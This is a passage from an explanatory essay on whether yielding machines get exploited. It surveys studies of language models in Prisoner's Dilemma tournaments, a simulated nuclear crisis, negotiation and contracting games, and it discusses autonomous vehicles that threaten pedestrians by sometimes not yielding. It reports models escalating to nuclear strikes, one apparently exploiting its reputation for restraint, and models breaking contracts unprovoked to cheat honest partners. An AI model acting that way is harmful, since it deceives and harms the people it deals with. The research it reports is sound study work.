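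Six of the tournaments started with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. Every player played every other, high-scoring strategies gained copies at the expense of low-scoring ones, and this repeated over five phases. The table shows the three standard tournaments with the more advanced models.

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI): cooperation rate | Copies at the end | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google): cooperation rate | Copies at the end |
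|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 3 | 85.2% | 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 2 | 76.8% | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 0 | 2.2% | 16 |

Cooperation was beneficial in long matches, where GPT-4o mini did slightly better than Gemini. In very short matches, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had been eliminated by the third phase.

A cooperative player can punish a defector only if there is another round. In the long matches, GPT-4o mini usually punished defection, cooperating only 15.5% of the time after a round in which it alone had cooperated. But when three in four matches end after one round, the score depends almost entirely on the opening move. Assuming that every strategy not written to defect or choose at random opened by cooperating, a player that always opened by defecting in the first phase would have averaged about 4.3 points on that move, compared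 with about 2.3 for one that always opened by cooperating. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of the match ending, then wrote that cooperating might build trust if the game went on.

Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that the two models' average scores in this tournament were so close, at 2.207 points a move for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o mini. The averages probably understate the gap, because Gemini's seems to include the later phases, after GPT-4o mini had been eliminated, when nearly every remaining player was a defector earning 1 point a round.

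Tit for Tat, a famous strategy that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, disappeared in the same phase as OpenAI's model. By the fourth phase, every strategy that opened by cooperating had disappeared, so OpenAI's model was not unusually weak here.

A final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the most forgiving of the three models. Claude cooperated again 62.6% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47.3% for OpenAI's model and 9.1% for Gemini. Yet Claude finished with five copies and OpenAI's model with three, so forgiveness alone doesn't explain who lost. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of two copies could easily be luck.

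Defection always scores higher in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike in chicken, so GPT-4o mini's generosity in the shortest matches would have lowered its score even against an opponent that always cooperated. The tournaments show that a model can cooperate when doing so lowers its score, but not that opponents become more aggressive because they expect a model to yield.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

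The games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) were closer to a contest of nerve. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, with 0 for returning to the starting positions and 450 for the first use of a nuclear weapon, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Whichever side chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, roughly in proportion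 to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead ended the game.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
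| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, though only relative to Claude and Gemini. Its average action scored 78, close to the score for a full-scale conventional assault. Claude averaged 187 and Gemini 183, both above the score for moving nuclear weapons to the front.

GPT-5.2's opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 was undermining its own threats by repeatedly de-escalating. Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 had earned a reputation for passivity, "and it was bullied accordingly".

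Some of Payne's own figures fit poorly with the idea that opponents learned to ignore GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of GPT-5.2's 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") and 29% of Claude's 34. If they had learned to ignore GPT-5.2, its threats should have worked less often than that. Payne replies that the difference appeared in how opponents rated each model's credibility. The figures also combine games with and without deadlines, which could hide a difference.

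The scoring is a bigger problem because the higher action takes territory. A model that stays low therefore loses ground to any opponent that goes higher, even one that has learned nothing about that model. If restraint invited aggression, we would expect opponents to escalate further against GPT-5.2 than against other models. They didn't in the one scenario for which Payne sets out the comparison. The game between Claude and Gemini reached 850, a threat to destroy cities, while the game between Claude and GPT-5.2 peaked at 575. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond hinting that they were considering nuclear weapons. With one game per pairing, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint may have lost it the contest while limiting the violence.

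The game also differs somewhat from chicken, in which both sides do worst if neither yields. Two sides that escalate equally take no territory from each other, although both lose forces. The game treats the result as mutual destruction only if both choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, and a side that launches alone can win. The rules therefore penalize pushing very little, and they do not reward a player whose restraint averts a catastrophe.

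### When the restraint ends

Under a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200, while the averages for Claude and Gemini barely changed. In one scenario, a contest for mineral rights, whoever led after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that it would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons, then used one and won.

In a 12-turn standoff with GPT-5.2, Claude was close to winning outright on turn 11. It judged that its opponent's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won immediately.

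Two of GPT-5.2's games against Gemini ended in full nuclear war, which GPT-5.2 had not chosen. In Payne's simulation, any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the model intended, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out attacks. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out nuclear war.

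Gemini had relied on GPT-5.2's record in both games. In one, it predicted an all-out conventional attack, citing how often GPT-5.2 had done less than it signalled. In the other, it wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

So a restrained machine can endanger others as well as lose to them. People who watch it hold back will estimate how likely it is to stop. After 18 restrained turns in a row, the probability rule used earlier for pedestrians gives a one in 20 chance of something worse on the next turn. That estimate is sensible if the machine's policy never changes, but if the policy changes when defeat is close, the estimate is far too low at that point, and the opponent pushes further than it would against a machine that had always looked dangerous. The drivers in Trende's simulator made a similar mistake when they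 relied on automated cars' reputation for caution, though the cars were not cautious. An operator that suddenly made its robotaxis less willing to yield, without telling anyone, would create the same hazard.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The game in which it chose tactical strikes shows little sign of a plan, because on the final turn GPT-5.2 signalled the same campaign it chose. A player preparing an ambush would more likely have signalled something mild.

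It is also uncertain whether deadlines caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines were more alarming. According to one prompt, whichever side hesitated faced total annihilation. According to another, the models had to consider all options when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first scenario, before the simulation enforced the deadline. This is some evidence that the deadline caused the change, but none of the nine games without a deadline used that scenario.

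In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 nuclear-policy scenarios as multiple-choice questions. In the scenarios about escalation, they sometimes added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of GPT-5.2's answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons by 4.2 percentage points, a much smaller change than the one in Payne's games.

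Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all five times on only 47% of the escalation prompts, and on 21% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's results come from a handful of games and could look different in a rerun. Still, if GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. The difference between its records with and without a deadline is therefore probably not just luck, whatever caused it.

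### Why did no model ever concede?

Eight of the 30 actions Payne gave the models were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to unconditional surrender. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of them. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times.

This counts against the idea that these models simply give in. GPT-5.2 lost four games without once deliberately giving ground. It kept contesting territory that it was steadily losing, but did not escalate as far as its opponents did. A driverless taxi with the same disposition would keep edging forward slowly when people stepped out in front of it, but they would usually still go first.

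Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the instructions discouraged concessions. One scenario told each leader that backing down would make allies defect, and others warned that it would trigger challenges around the world. Under the scoring rules, a concession also gave up more territory than any other choice. Human players with the same briefing might never have conceded either.

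The models look milder outside a competitive game. In Payne's simulation, at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of games. Jensen and colleagues instead asked multiple-choice questions about escalation, with no live opponent and no territory to win. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Gemini chose not to escalate at all in 58% of its answers. The comparison is rough, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one in a single question, and because the two studies used different versions of Claude and Gemini.

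### Haggling over real goods

People will probably ask language models to buy or sell things more often than to run a nuclear crisis. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the 186 deals from one of them, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

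Some participants wanted their agents to be nice because they would be dealing with colleagues. Others wanted hard bargaining and very low opening offers. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices, the gain shrank to roughly a dollar and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which was also not significant.

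The choice of model mattered more. In two of the markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as just as fair.

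This experiment does not show that skill beats aggression, because it tests the two very unequally. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and Claude decided afterwards which ones counted as aggressive. The estimate for aggressive buyers is also very imprecise. Its p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of about $4 in either direction, so the study would probably have missed an effect even if aggressive instructions had saved buyers as much as using Opus did. Claude also bargained on both sides, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial.

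An agent may fare worse against people. In Project Vend, an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small business from the company's office, staff talked Claude into giving discounts. They could keep asking and try new arguments, which nobody could do in Project Deal once trading had begun.

Timidity is only one possible reason for those discounts. Companies train chatbots to help whoever is typing, and that person is usually the principal, but in a shop it is a customer, who is a counterparty. An agent that gives customers whatever they ask for may be confused about whom it works for. Making it more aggressive wouldn't correct that confusion and might make it ruder to its owner.

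### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how agents lose ground. The researchers had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, bargain over a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each side had private priorities. In some trials, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. They ran 100 trials for each arrangement.

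Telling the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer and hurt the seller, even though the information should have helped the seller get a better deal. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is a perfect outcome, the buyer's average rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402.

The sellers' written reasoning often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, and their offers moved towards what the buyer wanted, but the sellers didn't ask for enough in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead.

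Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price followed the first price anyone named much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. If that holds against a determined opponent, the opponent might need only an extreme opening offer, without any threats. However, the researchers observed this pattern across ordinary trials and did not introduce extreme offers to test their effect.

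In an attempted remedy, both agents had to write down before each offer something they would concede and something they wanted in return. Deals became no more efficient, and among pairs that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

These results look more like poor bargaining than trained deference. As a buyer, the same model tended to withhold what it inferred the seller wanted, whereas a model trained to be deferential in general should have yielded in both roles. It may have learned a stereotype of salesmen as obliging. The researchers repeated the study with another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Qwen.

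### A partner who never pays

Newer models protect themselves better. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on supply contracts for a catering business. Over 11 weeks, the customer paid in some weeks, and the supplier bought ingredients and delivered dishes in others. Nothing enforced the contract. In some games, the model faced a program that never did its share.

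When that program broke the contract first, the models withheld their own side of the bargain in response in at least 89.5% of games, though some did so sooner than others. As a supplier facing a customer who never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing and Gemini lost 11.4 on average. Claude eventually stopped supplying, but only after losing an average of 19.6, a little over a third of what it earned from an honest customer.

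The models showed little restraint with honest partners. GPT-5.6 Sol, as a customer, broke the contract without provocation in 90% of games, typically by keeping the last payment once all the food had arrived. Claude, as a supplier, did so in 42%. The models were following instructions to maximise their own returns.

Sajja and colleagues then added an instruction not to break the contract first, or a reminder that the parties would deal with each other again. Breaches fell sharply, and so did the models' earnings. Much of the lost income was the profit from cheating an honest partner, which most principals should be willing to give up. But as suppliers, the models with both additions earned substantially less than a simple program that kept its contracts and planned its purchases well. The program was honest too, so honesty can't explain this gap, which is probably due to the models' weak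 planning.

### Trained restraint or weak bargaining?

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a stage of training in which a model learns to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If raters dislike aggressive answers, a model may learn to avoid escalation for its own sake, even in a game that rewards escalation.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning gives this some support. It wrote that it was losing and that its opponent might read restraint as weakness, but it held back anyway. Even when it chose nuclear strikes, it specified that they avoid cities. It also probably didn't lose for lack of ability, because in the deadline games it started winning once it started escalating, and choosing a higher action takes no special skill.

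But GPT-5.2 also underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, by an average of 43 points a turn, so it may have held back because of bad judgement rather than any attachment to peace. Safety training in general can't be the whole explanation either, since Anthropic and Google also train their models for safety, and Claude and Gemini escalated readily. The cause would have to be something particular to OpenAI's training, and Payne accepts that nobody outside the company can prove this.

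The cleanest test would have the same model play the same games before and after its safety training. None of these studies does that. They vary other things, some of which help answer the question.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Size | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | The model and the expected length of a match | Seven tournaments, each run once | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku |
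| Payne | The model, the scenario and the deadline | 21 games | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Anthropic | The model, and the owner's instructions | 69 people, 782 deals in four markets | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Cosentino and colleagues | What each side knew, and whether it had to plan trades | 100 trials per condition | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sajja and colleagues | The behaviour of the partner, and the instructions | 4,860 contract games, before the extra instructions | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol |

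Project Deal gives the best evidence that skill matters. Participants were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, which come from the same company and presumably had similar safety training. A weaker agent can therefore cost its owner money without being any more deferential. The best evidence that restraint alone can lose comes from Payne's simulation, though its rules reward escalation almost by definition.

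Two studies come closest to isolating restraint. Sajja and colleagues gave the same models the same contracts with and without an instruction to behave well. Wang and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, found that people cooperated less with a GPT-4 agent that always cooperated than with one that was slightly self-interested. Both studies created restraint with instructions, which an owner can quickly rewrite. Restraint from training might be harder to remove, but it might also disappear under pressure without warning, as GPT-5.2's seems to have done.

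Why an agent loses matters to anyone choosing one. If it bargains badly, the next model may do better without any change in its attitude to conflict, but if it holds back, a more capable model with the same training might hold back just as much.

The developers have already replaced most of these models. The tournaments used small, cheap models that were already dated when the paper appeared, and the catering study tested successors to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those successors mostly stopped dealing with partners who cheated them, and they frequently cheated partners who were honest. On that evidence, an honest business trading with a current model has more reason to fear not being paid than the model's owner has to fear that it will give in too easily.

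## Can a small, credible chance of not yielding deter people?

People push in front of a machine that always yields, but in theory even a slight risk of a crash would deter most of them. One remedy is to build a vehicle that occasionally doesn't yield. Fox and colleagues turned this idea into Sequential Chicken, a mathematical model that a vehicle's software can use to decide when to yield.

### How Sequential Chicken works

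The model describes a pedestrian and a vehicle approaching the point where their paths cross. It divides each path into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move slowly, by one square, or fast, by two. They can see each other's positions, but they cannot signal, swerve or stop. Moving slowly loses time, and reaching the crossing point together is a much larger loss. The model measures both losses in seconds.

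Suppose the vehicle and the pedestrian are both ten squares away. If both go fast, they will be eight squares away on the next turn. If only the vehicle slows down, it will be nine squares away and the pedestrian eight, so the pedestrian will normally cross first. To choose well at ten squares, each side needs to know how good these later positions are. The software therefore works backwards from positions where the result is certain, using them to solve the positions one turn earlier, and so on until it has solved them all. In Soni and Fox's vehicle this took several seconds at start-up, and afterwards the software only had to look up the answers.

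The game of chicken has two stable outcomes in which one side always yields and the other never does. Fox and colleagues wanted a solution for strangers with no shared history, who can't know which of them is supposed to yield. In their solution, both sides choose at random, with odds such that neither can do better by changing its own strategy. Driverless cars already have a reputation for yielding, so the assumption of no history is questionable for them.

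### A single decision

The simplest version has one turn. Yielding delays a side by one second whatever the other side does, and a collision delays each side by *U* seconds. If the other side goes with probability *p*, going causes an average delay of *pU* seconds. Going is therefore better than yielding when *p* is below 1/*U*, worse when *p* is above it, and equally good when *p* is exactly 1/*U*.

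The same is true for the other side, so the random strategies balance when each side goes with probability 1/*U*. Both then go and collide with probability 1/*U*². If each side loses 100 seconds in a collision, each goes once in 100 encounters and they collide once in 10,000. If each loses only three seconds, each goes once in three encounters and they collide once in nine.

### Several turns in a row

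Treating the encounter as a single decision assumes that two people who both yield lose only a second each. In practice they may still be in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) observe in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones, because they keep getting closer without settling who goes first.

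A simplified contest with ten turns shows how much this matters. A side that yields loses a second, as before. If only one side yields, the other crosses first and the contest ends. If both go or both yield, they are still level and one turn closer. If they are still level after the last turn, they collide and each loses 100 seconds.

On the last turn, if the other side yields with probability *p*, a side that goes loses an average of 100(1 − *p*) seconds. A side that yields loses an average of 1 + 100*p*, because the two also collide if both yield. These losses are equal when *p* is 0.495, and each side then expects to lose 50.5 seconds. Staying level one turn earlier therefore means an expected loss of 50.5 seconds instead of 100, and the same calculation gives a 0.490 chance of yielding. Repeating the calculation back to the first turn produces this table.

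| Turns left | Chance of yielding on this turn | Chance of having yielded by now, if the other side keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 8 | 22% | 38% |
| 6 | 38% | 73% |
| 4 | 46% | 92% |
| 2 | 49% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 98.9% |

Soni and Fox describe the same pattern in the full model. As the two sides approach each other, the chance of yielding on any one turn rises towards a half, so the chance of having yielded by then rises towards certainty without reaching it. A pedestrian who refuses to give way still faces the remaining 1.1% chance in the table that the other side has not yielded, and this is the threat.

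Two players who follow this strategy collide about once in 240 encounters, far more often than in the single decision. With shorter turns, a player loses less by yielding once, and collisions are rarer. Soni and Fox point out that with very small squares and perfect knowledge of each other's positions, there would be no contest, because one side would always be slightly ahead.

### What the vehicle gains

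In the ten-turn contest, each side loses an average of 1.1 seconds, counting collisions. If the vehicle always yields, it loses one second and the pedestrian loses nothing. In this model, then, the vehicle gains nothing by occasionally refusing to yield, and the two sides together lose more than twice as much as when it always yields.

A vehicle can still benefit from being firm if it is slightly firmer than the balancing strategy and pedestrians know it, because waiting is then their best choice, as in the earlier threshold calculation. Firmness can also help in a crowd, where a vehicle that yields to one person then has to yield to the next and loses far more than a second. Camara and Fox have this case in mind when they present the model as a solution to the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*.

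They also report that pedestrians yield more often when a crash would be worse for them than for the vehicle. This could make it rational for impatient drivers to buy heavy cars, until everyone else has one too. In the single decision above, however, each side's chance of going depends on how much the other side fears a crash, so in equilibrium a vehicle goes less often when the pedestrian is more vulnerable. Whether vulnerable people yield more therefore depends on details of the model, and observing real people is a better way to find out.

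### From board games to a real vehicle

Nearly all the tests so far come from the group that designed the model. In the earliest, 16 people played it in pairs as a board game. In some rounds, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither got any if they collided. Players collided more often in these rounds than in rounds without chocolate. They behaved as though collisions hardly mattered to them, which Camara, Romano and colleagues attribute to people treating a board game as something to win.

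In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues then had nine pairs of volunteers walk towards each other across a grid on the floor. At each turn, both held up a card to show whether they would move one square or two. The model fitted their choices best if they minded a collision as much as a delay of two thirds of a turn, or a little over a second, and departed from the best strategy in about 11% of moves. By contrast, Camara and Fox report that people in virtual reality, facing a simulated vehicle that could "hit" them, treated a collision as almost infinitely worse than a delay.

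Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real autonomous vehicle, a small single-seater. Twenty-seven pedestrians each crossed its path 20 times. Their written instructions said that, like a human driver, the vehicle would change its speed to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them. Every half-second, if the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to collide, the software chose at random between full speed and half speed, with odds from the model. The software treated a collision as being as bad as a 100-second delay.

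The researchers recorded 572 moments of conflict, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them. To produce as many close contests as possible, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing, closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. That adjustment tends to even out the results, so the 57% is weak evidence of who would win on a street.

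When the pedestrians yielded is more informative. Hardly any had yielded when they were four metres from the crossing point, but the proportion rose in an S-shaped curve as they approached, and nearly all had yielded by the end. The model reproduced this curve well when a collision was counted as equal to a three-second delay. It fitted less well in the last metre, where the few pedestrians who had not yet yielded almost always did, although the model gave them only about an even chance of yielding.

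The experiment had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields, so it shows that people often give way to a vehicle that sometimes doesn't yield, but not that they did so for that reason. They might have let a slow, unfamiliar vehicle go first anyway. A direct test would have the vehicle always yield to half the pedestrians and play the game with the others, for long enough that both groups learned what to expect.

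### Why did a collision cost only three seconds?

Nobody would accept being hit by a car to save four seconds. But the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, much slower than a walk, and was unlikely to hurt anyone. Having to put one foot on each floor tile also slowed the pedestrians to less than a third of their normal speed.

Participants also knew that the experimenter on board would stop the vehicle if they were in danger. The experimenter had to hold down a switch to keep it moving, and releasing the switch cut the power. The pedestrian then counted as "dead" and failed that crossing, but was unharmed. In effect, a vehicle that was meant to have a small chance of not yielding had a safety system that always yielded. All three emergency stops happened because pedestrians deliberately tested the experimenter, which is the kind of behaviour the model is meant to prevent.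 Three stops in 540 crossings is few, but other participants may have relied on the experimenter less obviously.

The three-second figure also covers near misses, because the model counts a crash whenever both sides are in the last squares, even if they do not touch. The fitted model assumes that both sides assign the same penalty to a crash, but the vehicle was using 100 seconds. The figure is best read as describing how people behaved in that room. A company that used it in a car would be assuming that pedestrians barely mind being hit, so the car would need a much larger chance of driving on to deter them.

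The vehicle needed an operator because, to let it play the game, the researchers had to hide pedestrians from its ordinary obstacle detection, which would otherwise have stopped it or steered around them. Commercial cars have similar safety systems, which would also override planning software designed to yield less often. If a company weakens those systems, the car loses its protection against mistakes.

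### Discomfort instead of collisions

Camara and Fox call it undesirable and unethical to make a vehicle hit people occasionally so that it can make progress. They propose a milder penalty: letting the vehicle come uncomfortably close to people who push in front of it. Research in *proxemics*, the study of personal space, has found that people dislike having others too close, even without contact.

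Mathematically, a mild penalty can deter people as well as a severe one if it is likely enough. Someone who would save one second by pushing would be deterred by a chance of just over one in a million of an injury they would give up a million seconds to avoid. A slightly better than even chance of a fright they would give up two seconds to avoid would also be enough. The fright would happen far more often than the injury, but it wouldn't put anyone in hospital.

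Some evidence suggests that pedestrians care about distance in this way. Camara and Fox used recorded encounters to estimate how much pedestrians mind being close to a vehicle, based on the distance between the two, their speeds, and whether the pedestrian crossed. But pedestrians may stay on the kerb when a car is near because they fear being hit, not because closeness itself makes them uncomfortable, and the two motives are hard to separate in these data.

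They also calculated the zone in which a pedestrian has to trust a vehicle, because the vehicle can still brake but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way. For a vehicle moving at walking pace, the size of this zone came within 4% of the "social" zone that the anthropologist Edward Hall described between people, which runs from 1.2 to 3.6 metres. The match suggests that personal space may be related to physical danger. It doesn't show how many seconds people would give up to avoid an intrusion, which is the number a vehicle would need.

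If discomfort does come from a sense of danger, it may fade as people learn that the vehicle always stops in time, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Soni and Fox suggest that discomfort could explain their low three-second figure, and that some pedestrians may have frozen in surprise when the vehicle got close. However, the slow speeds and the operator explain the figure at least as well. Soni and Fox recommend that future models give closeness and contact separate penalties.

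Deliberately making the public uncomfortable raises its own legal questions. The nearest precedent Camara and Fox could find was a Facebook experiment that showed some users sadder news without their consent and caused a scandal in 2014. Driving close to people also leaves less room for error, so a vehicle designed only to frighten pedestrians would probably sometimes hit one.

### Is it acceptable to threaten pedestrians?

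In a public consultation on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales asked whether a vehicle should ever be programmed to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move would face some chance of injury. According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis, about 60 of the 125 respondents were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions.

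Charles Fox, who helped design Sequential Chicken, gave the idea its strongest support. He argued that the software must include a small probability of hitting people or penalising them in some other way, although, as in nuclear warfare, a vehicle would very rarely carry out the threat. The law firm Mills & Reeve and the driverless-car company FiveAI made the more modest point that people who step in front of vehicles today already expect some risk of injury, and that vehicles would edge forward only at low speed.

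Human drivers do impose that risk, but mostly by accident. A driver who hits someone while looking at a phone didn't mean to, whereas this vehicle would have done what its designers intended. Defenders could reply that designers accept some deaths whenever they let a car travel faster than walking pace, and that the designers of a deterrent would prefer that everyone waited and the car never hit anybody. But a car driven at an ordinary speed can still brake as hard as possible for everyone it sees, while a car that carries out a threat has to drive on when it could have braked.

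The odds are also less reassuring for a fleet than for a single car. If both sides consider a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, the contest described earlier, with enough turns, produces about one collision in three million encounters. A fleet with a million such encounters a day would save people a few seconds at a time but hit somebody every three days on average.

The law would probably treat these collisions harshly. Camara and Fox warn that a court might regard a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated, and therefore closer to murder than to manslaughter. In Britain, prosecutors can charge a company with corporate manslaughter if a gross breach of its duty of care kills someone and failings by senior managers were a substantial part of the breach. This is often hard to prove against large companies, because their senior managers are rarely involved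 in everyday decisions, but a policy of occasionally not braking would presumably need their approval, which would make the case easier to prove. TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers* reports that the English commission later recommended making the company behind a self-driving system liable, instead of the human driver. Under that rule, a manufacturer could not shift liability for carrying out its threats onto its customers.

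Deterring people by making them uncomfortable avoids most of these problems if the vehicle always stops before touching anyone. Apollo Vehicle Safety, another respondent, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting a vehicle touch them. It thought deliberate contact was unlikely ever to be acceptable.

### People the threat cannot reach

A threat deters only people who notice the vehicle, understand that it might not stop, and can get out of its way. A child chasing a ball may do none of these things. In the ten-turn contest, the vehicle hits 1.1% of the people who never yield, whatever their reason. If a collision counted as being as bad as losing a million seconds, it would hit about one in a million of them. Most people the threat could deter would wait on the kerb, so the people hit would often be those it could not deter.

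Disabled people's organisations raised this in the consultation. DeafblindUK said that edging through would be acceptable only if the sensors could stop the vehicle before it touched anyone who was deaf, blind or unable to move away. A vehicle that meets this condition no longer poses a threat of collision, so it can get people to move only by making them uncomfortable. This has a similar flaw, because a blind pedestrian may not notice a silent vehicle coming close, and a wheelchair user may notice it but be unable to move quickly.

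Some people also have a good reason to stay where they are. The commissions gave the example of a group gathered around an injured person in the road. A human driver would understand why they were not moving, but a driverless car might not. The Freight Transport Association suggested that driverless cars edge through only when pedestrians are moving. Under that rule, a car would wait for the injured person and the people helping, but it would also wait for anyone who stood still in front of it, as two men did to a Waymo in San Francisco.

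A vehicle could instead try to recognise people who cannot respond, and always yield to them. It would endanger anyone it failed to recognise, and some bullies would learn to imitate the signs it relied on, perhaps by staring at a phone. Sorting pedestrians by appearance is also unfair. Fox told the commissions that age, gender and possibly even skin colour might help a car predict how assertive a pedestrian will be, but that using such stereotypes raised big ethical questions. Many respondents wanted the vehicle to hand control to a person on board when it needed to edge through a crowd, but a driverless taxi may have nobody on board who can drive.

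### When two firm machines meet

Fox and colleagues designed their model for two vehicles at an unmarked junction as well as for a vehicle and a pedestrian. Two cars that both follow the model will sometimes collide, because each must be a little unpredictable to keep the other from taking advantage.

Competition between manufacturers could make this worse. In the single decision with *U* at 100, if one company's cars go 2% of the time instead of 1%, every other car does better by yielding to them, so that company's passengers arrive sooner. If its rivals respond by making their own cars yield less often, the company loses its advantage and all of them have more crashes. Two cars that each go 10% of the time would collide in one encounter out of 100, which is 100 times the rate when each goes 1% of the time.

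Machines can settle who yields more easily than people can, because they can exchange messages or follow a shared rule, such as giving way to the car on the right. The collision risk in the model arises when position is the only signal, and Fox and colleagues suggest other forms of signalling to reduce it. A pedestrian has no radio link to a car, but two cars could agree by radio which goes first. They would then have no need for threats, provided that both manufacturers used the same system and neither programmed its cars to misreport who had arrived first.

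## Can a machine make bullying unprofitable without risking a collision?

A car that brakes for everyone can still penalize bullying. It gives way when someone pushes, so nobody gets hurt, then delays that person the next time they meet. If the person stops pushing, it goes back to cooperating. This largely avoids the credibility problem with threatening a collision, because people can easily believe that a cautious car will delay them.

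When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of later punishment can keep them cooperating, a result game theorists call the *folk theorem*. With the chicken payoffs from the laboratory game, a person who pushes past a yielding machine gains 30 points. If the machine pushes at the next meeting, the person does best to yield, and gets 20 points instead of 70. The loss of 50 outweighs the gain of 30 if the chance of a next meeting is above 60%.

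But in that game the punishment is itself a push, so both sides crash if the person pushes back. A cautious machine needs a punishment that is less harmful than a collision and cannot turn into one, such as making the other side wait.

### Stackelberg punishment

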